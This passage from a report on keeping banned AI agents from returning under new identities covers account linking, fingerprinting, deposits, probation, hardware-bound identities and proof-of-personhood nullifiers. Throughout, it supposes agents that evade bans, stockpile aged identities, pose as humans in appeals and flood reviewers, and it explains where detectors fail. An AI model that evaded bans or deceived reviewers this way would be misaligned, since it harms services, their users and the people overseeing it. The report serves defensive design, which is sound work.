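| Payment card or account | The same person or company is paying | A family, employer or agency pays for several people |
| Device | The same machine is in use | People share, resell or rent computers |
| Network address | The accounts connect from the same place | An office, university or cloud company has many users |
| Timing | One program or operator controls both accounts | Many programs run on the same schedule |
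| Contacts | The new account has taken over the old one's relationships | Colleagues and competitors have customers in common |
| Writing | The same author, or the same AI model | Thousands of people use that model |
| Task | The new account is continuing the old one's work | Somebody else has legitimately taken over the job |

Companies already combine such signals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of accounts that collected answers from its Claude models to train competing ones. Anthropic attributed one campaign to the Chinese company DeepSeek and linked the accounts in it through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. But recognising a network doesn't necessarily stop it. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a new account replaces each banned one, and that one network ran more than 20,000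 accounts at once.

A signal that means little for one account can be informative across many accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a fraud in which criminals attached stolen credit cards to Sybil accounts, topped up the accounts' balances and spent the money with colluding merchants. The platform had a general warning, unrelated to payments, for devices that disguise what they are. Accounts with this warning became unusually concentrated at certain merchants, and the concentration rose and fell 10 to 14 days after the fraud did.

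Linking can also lead a service from a small number of reported accounts to many more, though a mistaken link would spread just as fast. *ScamChatBot* (2024) describes giving X a list of 11,769 suspicious profiles. X confirmed abuse by more than 80% of them, and its internal tools then found over 3 million linked accounts, or about 250 for every profile on the list.

These were all large operations, which leave many matches to find. An agent that returns with one account at a time leaves fewer, and the best evidence on that pattern comes from cases involving human users.

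### Returning editors on Wikipedia

Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) describe *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* as the first data-driven study of people who return after a ban. Wikipedia's moderators had already verified that thousands of groups of accounts each belonged to one person. The researchers took 8,551 pairs from these groups in which the person opened the second account after Wikipedia had banned the first.

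Half of these people returned within about five days. Their second accounts were active for a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for their first accounts. Putting the medians into the model of repeated return gives an active share of about 42%, on a site where volunteers look for returning offenders.

The researchers trained simple statistical models to recognise returners at three moments. They measured the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen returner gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen other account. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

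- Before any return, the model had to predict which banned users would come back. It scored 0.78, mostly by using their editing history. Future returners had typically made 15 edits before their ban, while other banned users had made three.
- After a new account's first three edits, the model had to tell returners from ordinary newcomers. It scored 0.85.
- When moderators were about to ban the new account, the model had to tell returners from other offenders. It scored 0.90.

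The pages people edited identified them far better than their writing style did. On average, matched accounts had both edited 12% of the pages that either had edited, compared with 0.01% for mismatched accounts. Matched accounts also shared about 12% of their vocabulary, but mismatched accounts shared nearly 5%. The dates when accounts were opened and banned were no better than guessing when used alone.

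The researchers also tested whether a model could find the old account of a user known to have returned. It ranked the right account first at least 93% of the time, and in the top five 99% of the time. But it ranked only about 50 recently banned accounts, while the researchers had collected records of more than 1.35 million from Wikipedia. Searching all of those would produce many more chance resemblances.

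The data includes only people who were eventually caught after returning, so the results may not hold for those who were never caught. That group could be large, since Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit estimate that moderators identify only 10% of those who return. The data also leaves out people who came back and behaved well.

An AI agent's writing style comes largely from its model, which many other agents share, so vocabulary should be a less useful clue than it was on Wikipedia. The agent's task may be more useful, because if the shop's agent returns to finish the shop's website, it has to work on the same site.

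### Groups of AI-run accounts

Platforms can find crude automation on a large scale. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) reports 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X, 97% of which X had already suspended. Most of their activity was commercial, and they got reactions mainly from one another.

Accounts that write with a modern AI model are harder to find. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much harder by adding invented campaigns to real data from up to 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging service. Each campaign had 5 to 20 AI-written channels that mixed ordinary posts with a fictional story. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels were part of one.

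The best detector compared the meaning of posts, even across languages. It found every campaign whose channels pushed the story four times a day, and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels. When the channels pushed a vaguer story once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the real channels.

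Those errors fell unevenly. The detector flagged about 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), so the rates are uncertain. Channels that relayed the same sources as their neighbours were most at risk of being flagged.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then simulated innocent and guilty channels all run by the same AI model, and every detector failed. The typical innocent channel scored about 40 times higher on the detector's measure of coordination than its real counterpart, because the simulated channels were reacting to the same news in the same model's style. To catch 80% of the campaign, the detector had to flag more than half of the 120 innocent channels.

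This is a serious problem for detecting agents, because if most accounts on a service belong to AI agents built on a few models, ordinary activity could look coordinated. The flagged channels also included some that had only picked up a campaign's story, so a service could suspect an agent's victims as well as its accomplices.

### Identifying the model behind an account

A service can often work out which AI product is visiting it. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six web-browsing agents and 30 people to a test site. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT produced almost identical network traffic, but they moved the mouse and typed differently. A classifier trained on complete visits told the six products apart from each other and from the people with 100% accuracy. It was much less reliable after only three requests.

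Models are harder to tell apart when they run inside the same software. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on shopping and research tasks, recording only their actions on the page and the time between actions. They scored the results by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and reaches 100% when there are neither. Scores for individual models ranged from 45% on one task to 96% on another, while guessing would score about 7%. The average was 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after a hundred, so a service learns little from a short visit.

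These fingerprints are specific to a combination of model and software. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one browsing program and tested it on another, accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both programs restored most of it. The classifiers were also poor at detecting models absent from their training data. Programming agents may be similarly hard to identify when the software around the model is unknown, a case that *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does not test. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), which identified agent applications from network traffic, general-purpose agents were the ones most often confused with one another.

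Even a perfect fingerprint would identify the model, not the agent. Suppose the code host has a million accounts, and 5,000 of them belong to agents that run on the same model and software as the banned agent. The fingerprint narrows the search to those 5,000 accounts, but 4,999 of them are innocent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat two agents with the same underlying system and decision process as one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls it a critical gap that there is no certain way to pick out one agent among thousands of structurally identical ones.

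An account with a different fingerprint could still belong to the banned agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can change its model, software and server partway through a task, and its user will still regard it as the same agent. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to an agent's goals. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), two copies of a model may act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one.

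The company that hosts the model has better information, because it knows which customer account pays for each request. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose that an investigator put distinctive content, such as an unusual reference number, where the suspect agent will read it. The model company then searches its logs from around that time to find the account whose agent read it. If a banned agent and a suspicious newcomer both lead to the same customer, the service has much stronger evidence than a shared writing style.

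In tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, the search recovered every reference number planted in a conversation. A more flexible version looks for a combination of topics and styles instead of an exact string. It found 96% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. For web pages, the false-match rate was 10.6%. With 10,000 conversations under way, a 1.5% rate would produce 150 false matches, so Chocron and colleagues intend the results as a list for people to review. The method can't reach agents whose operators run the model on their own computers.

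### Why most flags would be wrong

Like document checks, detectors of returning agents can flag mostly innocent applicants, because honest applicants probably far outnumber the others. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 registrations, 100 of them from banned agents coming back, and its detector catches 90% of the returning agents but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 returning agents and 9,999 innocent applicants, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

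For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 innocent applicants. The AUC scores from Wikipedia don't show whether a detector can do this, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare returners are. The test on new accounts had about 57 ordinary newcomers for each returner, while this example has nearly 10,000.

A second check with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Then 81 banned agents and about 100 innocent applicants would fail both checks. In practice the mistakes are often related, because someone who works in the same office as a banned user may share that user's network, working hours and contacts, and so fail several checks for the same reason.

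The service could also run the detector only on accounts that others have reported for misconduct. If 50 of 2,000 reported accounts are returning agents, the same detector flags 45 of them and about 20 accounts that are not. Most flags are now correct, but the returning agents have had time to do harm before being reported.

Real error rates may also be higher than published ones. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that studies of bot detection often inflate their results by comparing bots with randomly chosen users, most of whom look nothing like bots. It recommends testing against harmless users who post as often as bots do, and on data newer than the detector's training data. For a banned agent, the hardest test would be telling it apart from innocent agents that do the same job on the same model.

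Niverthi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about people. They want moderators to use such tools only for egregious cases and never to punish anyone on suspicion alone, partly because overly strict automation discourages newcomers.

### When the original ban was a mistake

Linking accounts can also enforce a wrongful ban. A person whom a service wrongly bans today can often open another account and carry on. If the service correctly links the two accounts, it will close the new one too, even though the person did nothing wrong. A defence that makes bans inescapable for agents removes this informal remedy for everyone it covers.

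Users of Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, already describe this. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published its first ruling on a permanently closed account. The ruling, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the closure of an Instagram account that had threatened a journalist. Meta had also closed other accounts linked to the same user, two of which had targeted the journalist too, so linking accounts clearly has value for victims.

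But the Board also received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others had lost their accounts after strangers broke in and misused them. Some had opened a new account to pay for a service that includes customer support, and still got no useful help. Some reported that Meta then closed their new accounts because it doesn't allow banned users to open new ones.

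These comments show how Meta's mistakes can harm users, but not how often they happen, because the commenters chose to write in and the Board calls their accounts of the appeals process anecdotal. In the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, a Board member writes that small business owners can lose their livelihood and other users can lose their photographs and past conversations.

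In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI more to judge accounts and handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta closed their accounts for alleged fraud and rejected their appeal a week later, telling them, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

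Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned the five accounts that reporters asked about. Meta's figure doesn't include how many mistakes its staff made, so a 13% reduction could still leave many wrongful bans.

### What an appeal would need

The Oversight Board set out principles for fair appeals, but made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Users should be told which rule they broke and whether automation was involved. They should be able to explain their side in writing, and still have access to the reasons and the appeal form after losing the account. The Board considers an appeal ineffective if it only repeats the same automated process, and it wants human review to have priority in borderline cases.

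When a service closes an account because it believes the owner was banned before, the appeal has to cover both whether the accounts belong to the same party and whether the first ban was justified. A reviewer who considers only the link between the accounts would reject every wrongly banned person who had honestly tried again. The service should therefore tell the user which earlier account it means and why it closed that account. It can keep the details of its detector private, as long as an independent reviewer can see them.

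The appellant may also be an agent posing as a person. Given the false denial and fake review in the British test, a fluent and plausible letter is weak evidence of innocence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some systems assume a human is at the other end, and that this assumption is becoming less reliable. Appeals by letter depend on the same assumption. Agents could also submit so many appeals that human reviewers never reach the genuine ones. Limiting each account to one open appeal would reduce this risk.

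Reviewers can give more weight to evidence that exists outside the appeal, such as past invoices, a customer's confirmation or a live conversation with the account's owner. None of it is conclusive. North Korean IT workers, for example, have sent stand-ins to meetings. Demanding documents also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. One of the business owners in Constantin's article sent Meta identity documents without success after hackers had taken over her accounts.

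In many cases, proof that a human wrote the appeal wouldn't help the reviewer either, because an honest shop owner might ask an agent to write the letter and a dishonest one might write it by hand. For an agent's account, the reviewer needs a principal who confirms the appeal and takes responsibility for what the agent does next.

Suppose all 10,089 applicants flagged in the earlier example appeal, and reviewers reinstate 95% of the innocent ones and 10% of the agents. Then 9,499 innocent applicants and nine agents get in, and 500 innocent applicants stay locked out. At 15 minutes a case, the reviews take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. A forum might accept nine returning agents to restore 9,499 users. A bank that would not accept this could keep disputed accounts open but block payments until a reviewer decides.

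## Do fees, deposits and waiting periods keep a banned agent out?

A service that can't reliably recognise a banned agent can still make every new identity expensive, slow to obtain or limited in what it can do. But honest newcomers then face the same obstacles as returning agents, which limits how severe these measures can be.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose an agent earns its operator $50 an hour through misconduct, and the issuer revokes its credential after 10 hours. Each identity then brings in $500. A registration fee would have to exceed $500 to make returning unprofitable, and few honest customers would pay that to open an account. A deposit can be this large because honest customers eventually get it back.

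A deposit of just over $500 is enough to make misconduct unprofitable if the issuer always keeps it afterwards. If the issuer can prove only half of the cases, and so keeps the deposit half the time, the deposit has to exceed $1,000. If the agent's last token also keeps working for an hour after the revocation, the minimum rises to $1,100. The issuer must also hold the deposit for some time after a customer leaves, or an operator could close the account and collect the money before any victim complains.

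An honest hobbyist might run an agent that sorts family photographs and earns nothing. A $500 deposit would cost the hobbyist $25 a year in lost interest if it came from savings that earn 5%, or $100 a year if it were borrowed at 20%. A hobbyist who has no savings and can't borrow is shut out. A mistaken ban could also cost the hobbyist the whole $500.

The issuer rarely knows in advance how much an agent could gain. A $500 deposit is too large for an agent that can only post comments and far too small for one that can empty a company's bank account in a single call. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance, because one malicious decision can drain a pool of money long before anyone settles the dispute. Victims could claim the collateral, but it would cover only part of a large theft.

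### When losing the money doesn't matter

A deposit deters an operator who expects to feel the loss. Someone who pays with a stolen card loses only what the card details cost, and if the real cardholder has the payment reversed, the identity issuer has no deposit to keep. The issuer could keep the deposit if it accepted only irreversible payments. A thief would then lose stolen money that he could have spent elsewhere, but he would probably mind less than a hobbyist losing savings.

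Some agents and operators have goals that they don't measure in money. A state espionage operator could treat losing a $500 deposit as a minor expense, and an agent intent on finishing a task might not weigh the loss at all. In these cases the deposit, like a fee, limits the agent only by using up its budget.

### Computing work

A service could ask for proof of work instead of money, using computing puzzles like those Douceur examined. The applicant then doesn't need a bank account.

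As Douceur pointed out, a puzzle that stops a powerful attacker also shuts out weaker honest computers. Suppose a rented processor core costs 5 cents an hour. A puzzle that costs $500 to solve would then take 10,000 core-hours. The hobbyist's eight-core laptop would need 52 days to solve it, while an operator who rents 1,000 cores would need 10 hours. If the service instead chooses a puzzle that the laptop can solve in an hour, the operator pays only 40 cents to solve it, which the agent in the example earns back in about 29 seconds.

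In a 2025 discussion on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, one participant defended proof of work, arguing that although it is very inefficient, any device can pass it given enough time. Watson Ladd replied that attackers can have far more computing power relative to ordinary users than people might think. An agent that has taken over someone else's computers also doesn't pay for the electricity.

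### Probation

Probation limits what newcomers can do at first, for example with low caps on payments or actions per hour. Unlike a fee, it still restricts an agent that has stolen money or doesn't care about money.

Probation lets a service ask for a much smaller deposit. If the rules limit a new agent's possible gain to $1 an hour for its first two weeks, an agent that misbehaves immediately and loses its credential after 10 hours makes $10 instead of $500. A deposit of just over $10 would make this unprofitable, and it would cost the hobbyist about 50 cents a year in lost interest.

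However, the small deposit stops deterring the agent once probation ends. The agent could behave well for two weeks, misbehave for 10 hours and start again. It would have full access only about 3% of the time, but each round would bring in $500.

An operator can avoid even this limit by preparing identities in advance. With 35 identities, the operator could always have one in use and 34 at different stages of probation, for about $350 in deposits. Operators may also be able to buy identities that someone else has aged, as people already do with old social media accounts.

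A service can make it harder to stockpile accounts by basing probation on useful activity instead of days, and by restarting probation when an account changes hands or suddenly behaves differently. Counting activity probably works less well on AI agents than on people, since a program can easily keep dozens of accounts busy. Limiting how many accounts each principal can have on probation would work better, if the service could enforce it.

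Probation also does little to prevent harm that requires only basic rights. For example, an agent on probation may be able to hijack another company's agent just by posting a comment.

### What happened in a registry with very cheap identities

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and other users can review it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the registrations and reviews on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 reviews.

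| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers suspected of being Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing suspected Sybils | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

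The prices in the table are for reviews. Registering an agent also means paying for a blockchain transaction, but a single transaction on Ethereum created 182 agents, so each identity was probably cheap too. Most identities weren't working agents. On Ethereum, 53% never had even a link to a description.

To find suspected Sybils, the researchers traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouped wallets that led back to the same source. Honest reviewers could also share a source, for example if one employer funded them all, so the percentages are not the exact share of fake reviewers. But the wallets in the largest groups also reviewed long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

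Price differences between the blockchains don't show that a higher price reduces abuse. A review on Ethereum cost about 20 times as much as one on Base, and Ethereum had a smaller share of suspected Sybils. But BNB Smart Chain had the smallest share, although its reviews cost less than a tenth of Ethereum's. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, and all three prices were so low that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a substantial fee.

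These registries would offer little protection against a banned agent. The agent could register again, and one top rating can lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. If a service ended probation once a newcomer had good reviews, the agent could buy those reviews for a few cents. An owner can also transfer a registered identity and its history to someone else.

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

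- Registries should distinguish working agents from placeholders, and search tools should hide the placeholders.
- Each type of score should have a fixed meaning and range.
- Averages should give way to medians or similar measures that one extreme score can't move, with a limit on each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times.
- Each review should refer to a real payment or task. At least 98.7% of reviews on every blockchain had no such evidence.
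- The cost of influencing a score should rise with the money that depends on it, for example through a deposit that a reviewer forfeits after losing a dispute.
- Registries should group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and limit the influence of each principal instead of each wallet.

Requiring a payment would help less if one person owned both wallets, since the money would just move from one to the other. A limit per principal would deal with this, but only if the registry could tell that the same person owned both wallets.

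### Limiting the money at risk

By October 2026 people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain markets. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that limits how much honest buyers can lose to all of an attacker's identities combined. The system works even if no one knows how many of the registered identities are fake.

In AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to specific other agents. A payment goes through only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller can cover the full amount. If two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to one attacker's identities, the attacker can create thousands more identities and have them trust one another without limit. But every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of those two $10 links, so honest buyers can never have more than $20 in total at risk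 at once.

Each payment reserves the trust it uses, so two payments can't rely on the same $10 of trust. If the buyer reports good service, the system releases the reserved trust, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount paid. If the buyer reports bad service, the reserved trust is permanently lost.

A new seller can get its initial trust by paying a non-refundable fee to enter the market. A seller that pays $20 gets $20 of trust from a participant that the system's designers assume to be honest. If a banned seller returns and cheats its first buyers, it can take at most what it paid in fees. The fee therefore rises with the possible gain, so the designers don't have to choose one deposit for every agent.

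Under AgentValve, a patient seller can still profit by building a good record and then exploiting it. If the seller serves ten new buyers well at $20 each, its trust can grow from $20 to $220, and it could then cheat for up to that amount. Splitting itself into more identities won't increase the amount it can take.

The researchers tested a prototype on a local copy of the Ethereum software, using a network built from real 2026 transactions as well as artificial data. With up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents. That is expensive for small purchases, given that the median agent in Xiong and colleagues' payment data for Base had received 70 cents in total.

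An attacker could also pose as a buyer and make false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by restricting the length of each chain. If a chain can have at most four links, each dollar that the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents.

The protection against dishonest sellers depends on buyers reporting bad service in time. If a buyer gives no feedback before the deadline, the system releases the reserved trust, and the seller can use it again. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest buyers will meet the deadline, but an agent that shops without supervision may not notice poor work. The system also covers only payments, so it would not stop a banned agent from breaking into a computer.

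### One identity per security chip

The security chips that can tie a credential to one device can also make identities scarce. *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026) argues that AI is making CAPTCHAs and phone checks ineffective but can't remove the cost of a physical component. Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) applies this idea to a worldwide registry of AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and that body has not adopted it. Drake's company, 1id.com, already registers agents this way, so he has an interest in the idea. In April the company had little more than 20 test identities.

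The proposal has five tiers, and only the top two limit how many identities an actor can create.

| Tier | What holds the agent's key | Does a second identity require a second device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in the computer | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | No |
| Virtual | A cloud provider's protected key or simulated chip | No |
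| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

To enforce the limit, the registry computes a fingerprint from a key that is unique to the chip, or from the token's serial number. It never accepts the same fingerprint for a second identity, even after the owner retires the first. A chip can carry several keys certified by its manufacturer, and an owner could register once with each, so the registry accepts only one kind of key. Everyone uses the same registry, because if there were several, one chip could get an identity from each.

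A second identity therefore costs as much as another chip or token. Security tokens generally sell for tens of dollars. If one costs $50, the agent in the earlier example earns that back in an hour, so the price alone won't keep it out. Waiting two days for delivery might reduce its active share to about 17%, but an operator can avoid that delay by keeping spare tokens.

The need for a physical object may be a greater obstacle to an agent without an operator, which would have to find someone to buy the token and plug it into a computer. An agent on a rented cloud computer would usually qualify only for the virtual tier, where the cloud provider can create as many keys as it likes. In the lowest tier, an agent needs only a new software key. An April version of Drake's draft recommended allowing at most 20 software-only registrations an hour from one internet address, which would permit 480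 a day.

Under the October version, nobody who runs the registry may revoke an identity, so each service has to decide for itself which agents to refuse. The April version had allowed a dispute process to retire fraudulently registered identities. A service that accepts only the top two tiers can enforce its own bans well, because an agent that returns with the same chip always has the same identifier. The service doesn't have to recognize the agent by its writing style or payment details. But the agent can still use any service that hasn't banned it.

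The system also depends on the companies that check the chips. Drake acknowledges that a dishonest company could invent fingerprints for chips that don't exist, and that the registry alone couldn't detect this. Whoever has a chip controls its identity, so someone could let an identity age and then sell it along with the token.

A permanent identifier raises privacy concerns too, since services could use it to compare what an agent does in different places. *Scrappy* (2023) presents a narrower use of security chips, a protocol that lets a server limit how often each device can act while protecting the user's privacy. A service could use such a limit to slow repeated registrations without keeping a permanent record of each device.

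### Who bears the cost

All these defences are hardest on poor or new users. A fixed fee can exclude poor users well before it deters a rich offender. Chip rules disadvantage buyers of second-hand computers, because a chip that a previous owner registered can't support a new identity. The W3C participant who defended proof of work also worried that hardware checks would shut out users of open systems such as desktop Linux.

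Ladd answered that hardware is only one possible signal, and that services could also consider how long someone has had an email or social media account. This helps established users, but not someone opening a first account, and an offender may be able to buy an old account. Drake's answer is to keep basic registration free and the software-only tier open to everyone. Everyone can then get an identity, but services can still refuse agents in the lower tiers.

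Refundable deposits reduce the burden, especially if the issuer returns the money early. If the hobbyist who borrowed $500 at 20% gets the deposit back after three months of good behaviour, he or she pays $25 in interest in total instead of $100 every year. But a bad agent that behaves for three months also gets its deposit back. After that, it can lose only its good standing, which must be worth more than $500 to deter it.

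A sponsor can also pay for registration. Xiong and colleagues describe a platform called Execution Market that registered 194 agents on Base and transferred 125 of them to 40 wallets. That is about three identities per wallet, so sponsorship can help one person collect several.

A sponsor has more reason to be careful if its own money is at stake. A school could put down a single $500 deposit for a class of 20 ($25 per student) and lose it if any student's agent misbehaved. But the risk of losing money will also make a sponsor prefer people it already knows, and it may turn away the strangers who most need its help.

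## Does proof of personhood stop a banned agent from registering again?

Proof of personhood checks that an account holder is a real human who has not enrolled before, ideally without revealing who that human is. It limits how many identities an operator can have, whereas fees, deposits and waiting periods allow as many as the operator can afford or wait for. If a code host allows one account per verified human and keeps track of which humans it has banned, a banned operator needs another human to pass the check and can't get back in by paying the host more.

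Proof of personhood checks only the person. Someone who has passed the check can let an agent use the account, replace the model behind the agent, or run ten agents at once, and the credential stays valid. A ban therefore applies to the person and every agent they run, including harmless ones. An agent that no human controls shouldn't be able to enrol, so it would have to steal a person's credential or persuade someone to lend one.

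### How an issuer checks that someone is new

An issuer of personhood credentials must confirm that an applicant is a real person who has not already enrolled. Meeting an applicant in person shows that she is human, but she could still have enrolled earlier at another office.

Biometric systems compare a measurement of the applicant's body with those of everyone already enrolled. World ID, the largest proof-of-personhood system, scans the iris with a device called the Orb. Such a system wrongly rejects more newcomers as its membership grows, because each newcomer has to differ from every existing member. Suppose two people's irises match by mistake once in a billion comparisons. With 17.9 million members, the system would wrongly reject about 1.8% of honest newcomers as duplicates, and with ten times as many members, about 16%. Requiring a closer match would reject fewer honest newcomers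 but let more people enrol twice.

Verification also depends on the scanner not being compromised. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of the project's white paper, describes the Orb as the only trusted component in Orb verification. Anyone who took control of an Orb might therefore be able to enrol people who don't exist. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) quotes the project's expectation that determined attackers may fool or compromise the device.

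An issuer can avoid biometrics by relying on government documents. It records each passport or tax number used to enrol and refuses any number already used. This limits people to one enrolment only as strictly as governments limit them to one document. A person with two nationalities, for example, may hold two passports. The method also doesn't work for people without official identification, whose number *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) puts at about 850 million.

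In a vouching system, existing members confirm that they know the applicant, as in the peer-to-peer systems that Douceur studied, so no scanners or documents are needed. Friends can reliably say that someone is real, but they can't easily tell whether she has enrolled elsewhere, so she could get one credential through her colleagues and another through her relatives. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on trusted authorities to attest that each person is unique. Acquaintances attest only to reputation and real dealings.

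Simultaneous gatherings rely on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", at which organisers close the doors at a set time and give one token to each person inside. Many sites can do this at once. The method satisfies Douceur's condition that everyone take the test together, but it excludes people who are working, ill or far away. Dishonest organisers can also issue tokens for people who never came. If nothing links a person's tokens across gatherings, a banned person can return with a clean token after the next one.

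### How a service can ban someone without knowing who it is

Suppose Ana owns the small shop. When she enrols, her phone picks a long random number as her secret, which stays on the phone. The phone uses the secret to calculate a public key, a number that anyone may see because nobody can practically work out the secret from it. The issuer checks that Ana hasn't enrolled before and adds her public key to the list of people enrolled.

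To register her agent at the code host, Ana has to show that she is on the list. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves to the code host that she knows the secret behind one of the keys on the list, without revealing anything else. If the list contains 17.9 million keys, the code host learns only that she is one of 17.9 million people. If she sent her public key instead, every service she used would see the same key and could compare records.

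With this proof alone, Ana could still register a thousand times, since each proof would look new. Her phone therefore also sends a nullifier, a code that is always the same for one person at one service:

nullifier = hash(secret, service)

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, different inputs give unrelated strings, and nobody can practically recover a long random secret from its string. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that Ana calculated the nullifier from the secret that put her on the list, so she can't invent a new one.

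| Who registers, and where | Nullifier that the service sees |
|---|---|
| Ana's first agent, at the code host | 7c1e… |
| Ana's next agent, at the code host, with a new email address and card | 7c1e… |
| Ana's agent, at the mail provider | b840… |
| Another person's agent, at the code host | 03fa… |

When the code host bans Ana's first agent, it closes the account and adds her nullifier, 7c1e…, to a list of refused codes. A week later, her next agent applies from another computer under another name. The code host asks for a nullifier, receives 7c1e… again and refuses the application. It can tell that the same person has returned, but not that the person is Ana.

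The detectors in the section on recognising banned agents relied on resemblance, so most of the people they flagged were innocent. Matching nullifiers avoids this problem because two people's nullifiers are extremely unlikely to match by accident, even among a billion applicants. Any mistakes come from enrolment or from the original ban.

The same privacy limits how far the ban reaches. The mail provider sees b840… and can't match it to the code host's list, so Ana's agent keeps its email account. If the issuer kept no record of which credential is Ana's, it can't withdraw the credential either. Her nullifier resembles the once-only name that Friedman and Resnick proposed, with each service as a separate arena.

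A nullifier's scope can be even narrower than one service. Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals*, documentation for an earlier version of World ID, describes hashing the person's secret with a value derived from both the app and the action. The same person would then have different nullifiers for opening an account and posting a review. A code host that banned Ana's review nullifier wouldn't recognise her when she opened an account.

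### Earlier systems for blocking anonymous users

Computer scientists worked on this problem well before AI agents could open accounts. The operators of websites such as Wikipedia wanted to block vandals who used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, without blocking everyone else on Tor. Two designs from 2007, Nymble and BLAC, let them do this without learning anyone's name.

In Nymble, a user contacts a server that sees his internet address and gives him a pseudonym. A second server exchanges the pseudonym for tickets, each valid at one website for a short period. If the user misbehaves, the website sends his ticket to the second server and receives a code that identifies his later tickets, but not his earlier ones. The website can then block him, but only for a fixed window, such as a day, and he can return sooner if he gets another internet address. He stays anonymous only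 if the two servers don't combine their records.

BLAC, short for blacklistable anonymous credentials, lets a website block offenders without relying on servers that can identify users. Each visit leaves a ticket that looks unrelated to the user's other tickets, and the website puts offenders' tickets on a blocklist. Every later visitor has to prove, in zero knowledge, that none of the listed tickets came from their credential. The website therefore can't tell that two visits came from the same person, which a nullifier would reveal. But the work grows with the blocklist. If it contains 10,000 tickets, each visitor has to prove 10,000 separate facts, while a service that uses nullifiers only has to look up one code.

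BLAC still needs someone to decide who gets a credential. If a banned user can enrol again, the new credential passes every check. Nymble has a similar problem, because a banned user can return with a new internet address. Proof of personhood is meant to limit each person to one credential.

### The personhood-credentials proposal

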